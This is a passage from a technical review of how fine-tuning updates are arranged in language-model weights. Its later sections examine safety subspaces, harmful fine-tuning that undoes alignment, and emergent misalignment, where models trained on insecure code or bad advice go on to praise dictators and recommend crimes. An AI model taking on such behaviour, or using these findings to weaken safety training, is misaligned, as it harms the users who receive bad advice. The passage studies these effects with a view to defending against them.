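| Near-orthogonal updates | Helpfulness and verbosity, TS-DPO | Helpfulness and verbosity, ordinary DPO at full strength |
| Nearly parallel updates | Tulu-3 and its DPO version | Qwen2.5-7B Coder and Coder-Instruct |

Near-orthogonality is therefore not enough to ensure that updates avoid interference when combined. A defender could limit the claim to updates small enough for the linear approximation to hold, which would exclude the ordinary DPO updates at full strength. None of the experiments here clearly shows serious damage from small, near-orthogonal weight updates. But the linear counterexamples show that even the restricted claim isn't logically guaranteed, and applying it requires measuring the updates' size, which the cosine doesn't capture.

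Orthogonality isn't necessary for avoiding interference either. The Tulu-3 pair is an easy case because its two updates are almost the same, so there is little to combine. Tasks that share a useful skill are a better test. In Xia's comparison, the plain sum of updates did best on the two datasets of digits, whose updates overlapped most.

The evidence still supports the claim that lower cosines help, at least for CLIP models that combine many tasks. Both methods that lowered cosines improved the merged models while single-task accuracy held steady. This could happen because merging updates that overlap applies their shared parts too strongly. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the angle, because both methods probably also shortened the merged update. A fair test would choose the best scaling factor separately for each set of updates, including factors well below 0.3, and then compare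 merged updates of equal length.

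## Whether layer and block patterns show where a behaviour is controlled

Researchers usually compare updates block by block, which shows where training moved the weights but not necessarily where a behaviour is controlled. Training can move weights for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, and experiments that intervene on particular layers sometimes suggest that it is controlled elsewhere. Erdogan inferred from the longer updates in MLP blocks that the model adapts to preferences mainly there. One could similarly take a low cosine in certain layers to mean that the model handles two preferences separately there. Both inferences assume that a behaviour is controlled where the weights moved.

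### What the length of a block's update measures

The length of the update to a block b is

$$\lVert\tau_b\rVert=\sqrt{n_b}\;r_b ,$$

where n_b is the number of weights in the block and r_b is the root-mean-square change per weight. With the block sizes of Erdogan's model, an MLP update is about 2.2 times as long as an attention update if a typical weight moves equally far in both.

Adam-family optimisers, the usual choice for language models, push training towards this case. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with little influence on the loss barely move. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first step, this quotient is +1 or −1, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the update after the first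 step has length 0.032 in an attention block and 0.071 in an MLP block, whatever the training data.

In later steps, weights move by different amounts, depending largely on how consistent their gradients are. Over 100 steps, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves by about 100 learning rates, while one whose gradient changes sign at random drifts by only about 10. A weight with a small, steady influence on the loss can therefore move further than one with a large, erratic influence.

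Dividing each length by √n_b removes the effect of block size. If an MLP update were 1.5 times as long as the attention update in the same layer, its weights would have moved about a third *less* on average. But even this corrected figure doesn't show that the movement has anything to do with helpfulness. For that, one needs a control run with the same settings but without the behaviour, and a ratio of ratios:

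$$R=\frac{\lVert\tau^{\text{MLP}}_{\text{help}}\rVert\,/\,\lVert\tau^{\text{attn}}_{\text{help}}\rVert}{\lVert\tau^{\text{MLP}}_{\text{control}}\rVert\,/\,\lVert\tau^{\text{attn}}_{\text{control}}\rVert}.$$

Block sizes and any other causes that act equally in both runs cancel out. If R is close to 1, the long MLP updates are a general feature of training this model. R could easily be close to 1, since Altaf's half-swapped DPO control had an update as long as the real one.

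Erdogan's TS-DPO updates are longer in deeper layers. Block size can't explain this, because all the layers have the same number of weights. But the pattern isn't specific to preferences, because it also appears in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no separate preference for helpfulness. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how far the attention weights moved in OLMo 2 models of several sizes. In the 13B model, the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last one.

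Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through the network. With an Adam-type optimiser, a weaker gradient alone would make little difference to the size of the updates, because the optimiser divides by a running average of the gradient's size. Steadier gradients near the output would be a more likely cause of larger updates there.

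The layers with the lowest cosines are no easier to interpret. The seed baseline limits how high the cosine between two tasks can be, and it may vary between layers. Suppose two runs on the same preference have a cosine of 0.9 in layer 5 and 0.04 in layer 12, while runs on different preferences have cosines of 0.05 and 0.02. Layer 12 has the lower cosine between preferences, but its updates are mostly noise, and half of the little that recurs between runs is shared between the preferences. Layer 5 gives much better evidence of separate directions. The layers with the lowest cosines on a plot may therefore be the ones where training had the least effect.

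### How a matrix's position shapes its update

A matrix's place in the network also affects the direction of its update. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) divide a transformer's matrices by how they connect to the residual stream. The query and key matrices, which determine what each token attends to, read from the stream. The output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks write to it. The remaining matrices also read from the stream, but their results reach it only through an output matrix.

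The difference between reading and writing matrices matters because each token's gradient is the product g hᵀ, where h is the matrix's input and g is the gradient at its output. In a reading matrix, h comes from the residual stream, so the stream's few dominant directions shape the update whatever behaviour the training rewards. In a writing matrix, the factor in the stream's space is g, which depends on the loss and on how far training has progressed.

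To test this, Ruscio and Thompson compared seven base models with published fine-tuned versions, 14 pairs in all. They took the 50 strongest directions of the layer's inputs and measured what share of each update's squared length lay along them. They divided this by the share expected for a random update, so a value of 1 means the update is no more aligned with these directions than a random one. They did the same for the 50 residual-stream directions that most affect the next-token scores.

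| Matrices | Strongest input directions | Directions that most affect the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value and MLP input | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Attention and MLP output | 1.28 | 1.10 |

In all 14 pairs, the query and key updates favoured the input directions over the directions that affect the scores. This pattern also appeared late in pre-training and after quite different kinds of fine-tuning, so finding it in a helpfulness model would not by itself show that helpfulness is about how the model reads its inputs. Ruscio and Thompson trained three copies of one Pythia-410M checkpoint for 128 steps each, one with continued ordinary text prediction, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. The query and key updates had values of 6.9, 3.5 and 3.7 for the input directions. For the directions that affect the scores, the output matrices had a value of 1.42 in all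 three.

The DPO copy barely learned the preferences, with an accuracy of 46% to 55% relative to its starting checkpoint. Ruscio and Thompson count this as a limitation because it means they cannot attribute differences between the copies to the training objectives. It also makes the result more striking for the question of where a behaviour is controlled, since the pattern appeared even though the model had hardly acquired the behaviour.

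They also broke the link between inputs and errors by pairing each token's error (g) with a different token's input (h). In the DPO copy, the raw gradient's value for the input directions was 7.6 with the correct pairing and 7.9 with the wrong one. The preference for these directions therefore comes from the inputs alone. Adam's rescaling reduced the value to 3.1, so the optimiser also shapes the direction of the update.

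These effects are real but leave a lot unexplained. In a model with a residual stream 4,096 wide, a value of 2 means that only 2.4% of the update's squared length lies along the 50 input directions. If two otherwise independent updates shared a tilt of this size, their typical cosine would rise by less than 2%. The position of a matrix can explain systematic differences between kinds of matrix, but not why a particular pair of behaviours has its cosine.

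### Changed, sufficient and necessary

The phrase "where a behaviour is controlled" covers several questions with different answers. Suppose that fine-tuning adds an update τ to the starting weights θ₀ and raises a score B, which measures some behaviour. Choose a set S of blocks, and let τ_S be the part of the update that belongs to them. One can then ask:

- *Did the weights change there?* They did if τ_S is long by some suitable standard.
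- *Is the change there sufficient?* It is if B(θ₀ + τ_S) is about as high as B(θ₀ + τ), so that adding only this part to the starting model produces the behaviour.
- *Is the change there necessary?* It is if B(θ₀ + τ − τ_S) falls back to about B(θ₀), so that undoing only this part removes the behaviour.

For example, suppose training changes three blocks. The change in block 1 raises a quantity a from 0 to 1, the change in block 2 raises b from 0 to 1, and the weights in block 3 change ten times as much without affecting the behaviour. If the strength of the behaviour is the larger of a and b, the changes in blocks 1 and 2 are each sufficient and neither is necessary. If it is the product ab, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. In both cases, block 3 has the largest update.

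Sufficiency and necessity come apart here because the blocks interact. In the linear approximation they can't interact, because the change in the model's scores is a sum with one term for each block:

$$J(x)\,\tau=\sum_b J_b(x)\,\tau_b ,$$

where J_b(x) contains the columns of the Jacobian for the weights in block b. If a block contributes 30% of the change in a score when added alone, removing it takes away the same 30%.

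Erdogan's TS-DPO models are linear in this sense, so one Jacobian-vector product per block would give each block's contribution to the scores on any prompt. These contributions would show how much of the trained change in the scores comes from the MLP blocks, which the lengths of the updates don't measure.

### Training only some of the weights

Some experiments use a looser test of sufficiency, which is whether *any* update to a set of blocks can produce the behaviour. Researchers freeze the rest of the model and train only those blocks. The best-known example in the literature on combining updates is by Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*. They fine-tuned only the attention blocks of CLIP on the eight image tasks from the earlier merging experiments, then added up the updates. The table gives the merged models' average accuracy in per cent.

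| Training method | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 70.00 | 74.75 | 84.40 |
| All weights, tangent space | 76.26 | 79.01 | 85.53 |
| Attention weights only | 78.37 | 80.44 | 87.91 |

The single-task models lost little accuracy. On ViT-B-32, their accuracy was about 90%, estimated in the same way as for OrthoReg, compared with 91% after training all weights. The gain in merging therefore comes from less interference. The method also raised the merged performance of Flan-T5-base, a text model, from 73.2 to 85.3, averaged over seven language-understanding tasks.

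Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to linearity. The linear approximation matched the real network's accuracy more closely with attention-only updates than with updates to all weights. But part of this difference could again be due to the size of the updates. Attention blocks contain about a third of the weights in the layers of these image models. If each weight moved as far as in full training, the attention-only update would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, times as long as the full update, and networks tend to behave more linearly under shorter updates. Training an equal number of randomly chosen MLP weights would help to separate the two explanations.

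The experiment shows that training only the attention blocks is useful for merging models, but not that those blocks control the tasks when all the weights can change. Freezing the MLP blocks forces the entire update into the attention blocks, so its location reflects the researchers' choice. Lee and colleagues make the opposite choice by default, changing only the MLP blocks when they merge language models, and some of their merges improved on the base model.

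Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA adapters on one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of trainable weights and two seeds for each group, and measured how much supervised fine-tuning lowered the loss on new examples. Adapters on all the matrices lowered it by 0.248. Adapters on only the query and key matrices lowered it by 0.205, those on the output matrices by 0.244, and those on the value and MLP input matrices by 0.250. If successful training on a group of matrices showed that instruction-following is located there, it would be located in almost every part of the model.

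The layers in which weights move most can also be poor places to train. Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo 2 models into five segments from input to output and trained LoRA adapters on chosen segments, keeping the total number of trainable weights nearly constant. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 37.5% when they trained a single middle segment and 28% when they trained all layers. The 1B model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last segment and 19% when they trained all layers. They divided the 13B model more finely, into tenths. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, was highest (47.7%) when they trained the fifth tenth and lowest (38.2%) when they trained the last tenth, even though attention weights in that model move furthest in the last layers.

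The segment that worked best in the 7B model is probably even further from the output than the paper suggests. Zhao and colleagues call it "upper-middle", but the first digit in their notation stands for the bottom layers, so the segment appears to be the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input.

Their results support the claim that training the middle layers works well for these tasks, which is narrower than their conclusion that alignment is localised there. To test what ordinary training changes, they also swapped segments between the base models and their fine-tuned versions. In the 13B model, swapping the first or last fifth lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. Differences this small are weak evidence for any location. MMLU may also be the wrong test, because instruction training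 is mainly meant to change how a model responds, not what it knows.

### Patching activations

To test where a behaviour is controlled, activation patching runs two models on the same text and copies the hidden states at one layer of the first model into the second. The second model's later layers then continue from the copied states. If the second model now shows the first model's behaviour, the copied states carry something that affects that behaviour.

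Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied this to Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, the model Erdogan started from. For 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, he measured how much each patch changed the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Copying states from the Instruct model into the base model shifted this difference towards the preferred answers, mostly when he patched middle layers. He then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each of the 16 layers. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient.

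This result, from a model closely related to Erdogan's, does not clearly locate preferences in a single layer. The coefficient of layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger distance there goes with a *smaller* shift towards the preferred answer. One would expect the reverse if the difference at that layer carried the preference. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the others, and distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be closely related because each layer adds to the same residual stream. With only 80 pairs, LASSO might have selected layer 7 or 9 on a slightly different sample.

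Patching hidden states can't isolate the effect of one layer's weights either. The hidden state at layer 8 contains the outputs of all earlier blocks, so a patch there carries over everything the Instruct model has computed so far. Patching every token's hidden state at the last layer should therefore make the base model's output almost identical to the Instruct model's. If patches in late layers have little effect, the two models' preferences on these pairs can't differ much overall, and the large effect in the middle layers may come from feeding one model's states into the other's later layers.

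The size of the effect makes this worry more serious. In a related test at layer 9, the average shift in log-probability was about 160, which would multiply the relative odds of the preferred answer by e¹⁶⁰. That seems far too large to come from learned preferences alone. The Instruct model also differs from the base model in much more than its preferences, so even a result without this problem would be about instruction training in general.

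### Transplanting layers

Transplanting weights tests more directly whether a change in certain blocks is sufficient to change a behaviour. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, did this for sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. They measured sycophancy by asking the model factual questions, challenging its answers, and recording how often it gave in. The DPO stage of training made the model more sycophantic, even though a language model used as a judge classified fewer than 1% of the training answers as sycophantic.

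To prevent this, Fel and colleagues estimated a direction for sycophancy in the hidden states of layer 17 from the average difference between conversations in which the model gave in and those in which it held firm. They then repeated the DPO training with a penalty on how much the model's preference between two answers depended on that direction. The resulting model kept DPO's gains in general ability, and its sycophancy stayed close to the level before DPO.

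This gave the researchers two models trained on the same preference data, an ordinary DPO model and a less sycophantic penalised model. They moved blocks from the penalised model into the DPO model and measured how much of the reduction in sycophancy transferred. A single block from before layer 17 transferred at most 20% of the reduction, and blocks from after layer 17 transferred none. Five consecutive blocks transferred up to 76%, and the most effective groups ended at layer 17 or 18. In all these hybrids, average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the DPO model's.

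This is much better evidence of where the behaviour is controlled than a plot of update lengths. It shows that the changed weights in five layers are sufficient for most of the effect, and that transplanting them hardly affects the benchmarks. In this case the update lengths would also have identified the right groups, since the two models' weights differed most in the most effective ones.

But the location probably results from the method. Training can satisfy a penalty at layer 17 by changing the layers that produce the sycophancy signal or the later layers that use it. Here it seems to have changed mainly the layers just before the penalty, as Fel and colleagues conclude. If they had put the penalty at layer 12, the effective blocks might have been around layers 8 to 12. Repeating the experiment with the penalty at several depths would show whether the location is specific to sycophancy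 or depends on where the penalty is placed.

The transplant also concerns the difference between two training runs, so it doesn't show that the original increase in sycophancy came from changes in those five layers. A later correction can counteract a problem that began elsewhere. To test where the increase came from, one could return those layers of the DPO model to their pre-DPO values. Moving the ordinary DPO blocks into the penalised model would test whether the changes in those layers are necessary for the reduction.

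### When localisation methods disagree

Different methods can locate the same behaviour in different places, even within one model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B-Instruct chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. It uses linear probes, activation patching and gradient-based estimates of each component's effect, and reports that four analyses agree on layers 17 to 35.

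The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because those are 19 of the model's 36 layers. Within that range, the methods point to different places:

| Method | Where the effect is strongest |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for the preference | Layer 26 |
| Patching and gradient-based estimates, attention blocks | Layer 24 |
| Patching and gradient-based estimates, MLP blocks | Layers 31 to 35 |
| Steering, by adding a vector to the hidden states | Layers 19 to 22 |

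The probe was most accurate at layer 26, where it identified the preference with 99.2% accuracy, but steering was much more effective a few layers earlier. At layer 22, the best steering vector multiplied the relative odds of choosing the long-term option by about 3.4. A probe finds where information is easy to read, which can be after the model has already used it, whereas steering has to change the information before later layers use it. For example, a vector added at layer 26 is too late to affect the attention block in layer 24, which a vector added at layer 22 can still influence.

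A probe may work well in certain layers because many kinds of information are easy to read there, not because those layers are special to the behaviour. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained probes for an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning steps. These probes reached about 95% accuracy across layers 19 to 31, nearly the same region.

The layers that patching identifies also depend on the task. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether the model could classify time horizons as short or long, patching again identified attention in layer 24, but the important MLP blocks now included layers 8 to 11, well outside the region they had found for preferences. Both results could be right, because identifying a time horizon and acting on it are different tasks.

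Even an intervention that reliably finds the weights that control a behaviour doesn't show that those weights serve only that behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers selected 1,000 weights whose removal would suppress sycophancy. They separately selected 1,000 to suppress a useful behaviour, changing an answer when a reliable source contradicts it. About a third of the weights appeared in both selections. In a model with a billion weights, two random selections of this size would share about 0.001 weights on average. Repeating the sycophancy selection with other seeds and examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so a third is almost half the overlap one could expect if the two behaviours used exactly the same weights. A control selection for recalling facts overlapped far less.

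The stable selection suggests that sycophancy depends on particular weights. But the researchers also found that changing the selected weights altered how the model responded to information in its prompt more generally. A model that no longer gives in to false objections might also ignore correct ones. Fel and colleagues checked their transplants using the average of six benchmarks, which could easily fail to show such a side effect.

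## Whether alignment occupies its own part of the weights

Sycophancy seems to share some of its weights with a useful behaviour. Alignment as a whole, meaning a chat model's trained tendency to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests, might overlap with other behaviours too. If alignment had weights or directions of its own, developers could protect them during further fine-tuning. Some defences already assume that it does. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that project a new update onto directions taken from the alignment update, or away from existing safety features.

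### Selective impairment and collateral damage

Neuroscientists test for separate functions by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Half of this pattern isn't enough. If removing some weights ruins a model's refusals but not its arithmetic, refusals may simply be easier to disrupt.

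Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn the test into a score for two tasks and two components. They remove one component at a time and measure accuracy on both tasks. The selective impairments s₁ and s₂ are the losses on the task that each component is supposed to serve, and the collateral damages c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the other task. The double dissociation index is

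$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(0,\;\min(s_1,s_2)-\max(c_1,c_2)\big).$$

If the selective impairments are 40 and 30 percentage points and the collateral damages are 5 and 10, the index is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A component that damages everything equally scores 0.

The score also depends on what may count as a component. Saha and colleagues multiply the hidden state h by a matrix Q and split the entries of Qh into a block for each task and a remainder. They allow three kinds of matrix:

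- *Unit-level*: Q only reorders the entries, so each component is a set of neurons.
- *Orthogonal*: Q rotates the space, so the components are perpendicular subspaces.
- *Linear*: Q is any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space, so the components can lie at an angle to each other.

These levels are nested. A network that is modular at the unit level is also modular at the other two, but the reverse doesn't hold.

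At the linear level, functions can be separable even when their directions are far from orthogonal. Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and the hidden state is 2a + b = (2.6, 0.8). Setting the coefficient of a to zero leaves b = (0.6, 0.8), but projecting out everything parallel to a leaves (0, 0.8), because it also removes b's component along a.

Saha and colleagues ran the full test on 256-unit recurrent networks, which process an input step by step. One set of networks learned 11 cognitive tasks, and the researchers tried to separate two that share no computation: pointing away from a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Another set received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a context signal indicated. Softplus and tanh are the functions the units apply to their input.

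| Network and functions | Unit-level DDI | Orthogonal DDI | Linear DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

The tanh networks did not look modular when examined one neuron at a time, but they had subspaces that could be removed selectively. The flexible matrix did not create this separation by itself. In the motion and colour networks, random matrices with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Among the 11 tasks, pairs that share a computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

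The motion and colour networks also show that two directions can be nearly orthogonal without either having much effect on accuracy. For each variable, Saha and colleagues found the single axis in the hidden states that best predicted it. The two axes had an average cosine of −0.03, but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. They found subspaces that allowed selective removal only when they stopped requiring the subspaces to be perpendicular. Part of the difference may come from size, since these subspaces had about 15 dimensions and each axis had one.

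The evidence for larger networks is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content from style in image models such as Swin and ConvNeXt, and syntax from meaning in three language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They call these dissociations under ablation too, but tested them by retrieval, checking whether an input's nearest neighbours in the "style" subspace share its style. Like a probe, this shows only where information is easy to find, and they name behavioural tests as the next step. All their experiments concern hidden states, so they show what it would take to demonstrate convincingly that weight updates are separate, but don't demonstrate it.

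### Comparing alignment, harmful and useful updates

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a part of the weights specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, each with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. The alignment update is the difference in weights between the developer's base model and its aligned version. Because that update also reflects general instruction training, they made a narrower safety update by fine-tuning the base models on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of question-answer pairs labelled for safety.

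They then trained the aligned and safety-tuned models further in two ways: on 20,000 maths problems, to produce a useful update, and on 4,000 unsafe answers, to produce a harmful one.

To compare two updates, they took the strongest output directions of each until these accounted for a chosen share η of the update's squared length. If this takes k₁ directions for one update and k₂ for the other, collected in matrices Q₁ and Q₂, the overlap and its chance level are

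$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\max(k_1,k_2)}{d},$$

where d is the number of output dimensions. This is the subspace overlap from earlier comparisons, extended to sets of different sizes.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the safety-tuned models, the maths and safety updates overlapped most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did.

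Ponkshe and colleagues argue that alignment training and harmful training both change how safe a model is, so a safety subspace should contain the directions shared by the two. But useful and harmful training share more than alignment and harmful training do. The researchers therefore infer that the strong directions form a general learning subspace, through which fine-tuning changes any kind of behaviour.

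They tested this inference on behaviour with projection experiments. They kept only the part of a useful or harmful update that lies along the strongest directions of the alignment update, and compared it with the part along random directions. The two parts had about the same share of the update's squared length, but the part along the alignment directions usually affected behaviour more. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The percentages are calculated from their reported GSM8K accuracies and harmfulness scores, which are a language model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of answers to harmful requests.

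| Aligned model | Maths gain kept, alignment directions | Maths gain kept, random directions | Harm kept, alignment directions | Harm kept, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the alignment directions roughly doubled both the harm and the maths gain, which fits the idea of a general learning subspace well. In the three larger models, these directions kept far more of the harm than random ones did, but little or no more of the maths gain. That looks like a partial link to safety, which Ponkshe and colleagues leave out when they conclude that the directions amplify both kinds of behaviour alike.

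The evidence for such a link is weak. The accuracies have only two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 in Qwen2.5 7B amounts to 14 percentage points in the table. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data, the difference between alignment and random directions disappeared in Llama 2 7B but remained in Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers also used the mixed data, one fifth of which was harmful, to test the proposed defence directly. They removed the strongest alignment directions from the update produced by training on this data. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing these directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

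The failure seems fairly robust. Ponkshe and colleagues also couldn't separate safety from learning when they restricted the projections to a single layer, which they tried in ten layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, or when they used a version of Llama 3.2 1B that they had trained for safety with DPO. In the two models they checked, general knowledge stayed steady and refusals of harmless requests stayed rare, so neither a general loss of ability nor excessive caution explains the changes in harmfulness.

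### What shared strong directions leave open

The order of the overlaps that Ponkshe and colleagues found could partly reflect how each update was trained. The useful and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same optimiser settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own post-training. That difference can't explain the results for safety-tuned models, where the researchers trained all three updates. But the harmful update was trained on a fifth as many examples as the useful one, so its strongest directions may contain more noise. The researchers also had no second harmful run as a baseline, and in Altaf's language models, even the updates from two runs on the same kind of data overlapped only partly.

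Overlap also ignores sign. Ponkshe and colleagues reversed the alignment update to represent a return to the unaligned model, but this didn't change the overlap. The measure therefore can't distinguish a harmful update that undoes alignment from one that extends it.

A harmful update could also break safety without reversing the changes that alignment training made. Suppose a model can refuse only if it recognises a request as harmful and then acts on that recognition. Alignment training might strengthen the second step, while harmful training weakens the first. The two updates could then share no directions, even if both steps served only safety.

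Finally, strong shared directions can hide weak separate ones. Consider the updates

$$\Delta W_1=10\,u_0v_0^\top+u_1v_1^\top,\qquad \Delta W_2=10\,u_0v_0^\top+u_2v_2^\top,$$

with perpendicular directions of length 1. The shared part accounts for 99% of each update's squared length, so the overlap is 1 for any η up to 0.99. If refusals depended only on u₁ and maths only on u₂, the two functions would still be perfectly separable. Raising η brings in the weaker directions, but it also raises the chance level. If each update needs 900 of 1,000 output dimensions, even random subspaces have an overlap of 0.9.

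The projection experiments are limited in a related way, because they tested directions chosen by their strength in an update, or at random, and not by their effect on safety. Saha and colleagues found their subspaces by searching for ones that supported each task, and a similar search could find a safety subspace where Ponkshe and colleagues' method failed. The safety experiments are strong evidence against defences built on the strongest alignment directions, but they don't justify the broader conclusion that safety isn't linearly separable in language models.

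Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that safety might also be separable in a nonlinear way. For example, the same direction might control refusals on harmful prompts and ordinary instruction-following on others. No fixed projection could then isolate safety, even though the two behaviours would be separate on any given prompt.

### Misaligned models with shared parts

Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic case of behaviours failing to stay separate. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed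 the effect, so learning to write such code does not inevitably cause broad misalignment.

If different kinds of harmful training lead to the same broad behaviour, they may change the same part of the model. Nadaf, Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. This overlap would be expected if misalignment had a common location, but also if fine-tuning changed the same subspace whatever the task. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with updates from harmless training under the same settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in hidden states, which narrow fine-tuning shifts in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

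Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for components that misaligned models share. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each model, they found a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model, to see which heads moved its hidden state furthest along that direction.

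Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five of 368 in all three models. Three independent random selections of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. But some heads may have a large influence after any fine-tuning, so the ranking from a harmlessly fine-tuned model would be a better comparison than chance.

Haseeb and Tahir then tested the top five heads of each model. As the misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of these heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

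| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the answers stayed coherent after the replacement. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. On average, transplanting these outputs from another misaligned model restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

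This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to misalignment, but weaker evidence that misalignment occupies its own part of the weights. Like other activation patching, the experiment doesn't isolate changes to the heads' own weights, as Haseeb and Tahir note. It covers one base model and nine test prompts. By the standard of double dissociation, it clearly shows a selective impairment but leaves most collateral damage unmeasured. The only check of other abilities was 30 simple maths questions, on which accuracy changed by at most one answer.

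### Blocking a persona in the hidden states

Nadaf tested whether a structure that exists before the harmful training carries the misalignment. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference between the hidden states reflected only the description of the speaker. From these differences, he extracted a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code). The subspaces of different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, more than 600 times chance.

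Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the residual stream at three layers on every forward pass during fine-tuning on harmful advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

The removal stopped the broad misalignment from forming, but it also appeared to eliminate the narrow behaviour the model had been trained on. The share of answers that gave bad advice in the trained field fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This drop doesn't show that the two behaviours depend on the same subspace, because Nadaf measured both with the same alignment score, and anything that makes all answers better aligned lowers both measures. He also didn't test the model's general abilities after this intervention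 or its ability to portray a bad character on request, so we don't know what else the removal affected.

The random control is also imperfect because it matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the residual stream they carry. The persona projection may therefore have been a larger disturbance, although the model's answers became more coherent, which is evidence against this.

### Why the same projection did nothing to the weights

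Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight gradient, to keep the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream from learning to write along the persona directions. Misalignment was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it, and the model still learned most of the narrow lesson (0.819 compared with 0.902).

The algebra of a single writing matrix shows how this can happen. Let P be the projection onto the persona subspace, W₀ the original matrix, ΔW its update and h its input after fine-tuning. The part of the output that lies in the persona subspace is

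$$P(W_0+\Delta W)\,h = P W_0 h + P\,\Delta W\,h .$$

Blocking the update along the subspace makes the second term zero. The first term can still change, because the original matrix already writes along the persona directions and earlier layers can change its input h. For example, suppose an update in layer 10 writes along a direction r that is perpendicular to the persona direction p, and a frozen matrix in layer 15 maps r to p. The persona direction then appears in the residual stream even though no update has a component along p. Projecting p out of the hidden states removes it at the chosen layers, whichever weights produced it.

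A weight update can therefore be exactly orthogonal to a behaviour's activation direction and still cause that behaviour. This means that a direction found in the hidden states may not, when applied to the weights, show where fine-tuning stores the behaviour. Nadaf reports that, in weight space, the persona directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance.

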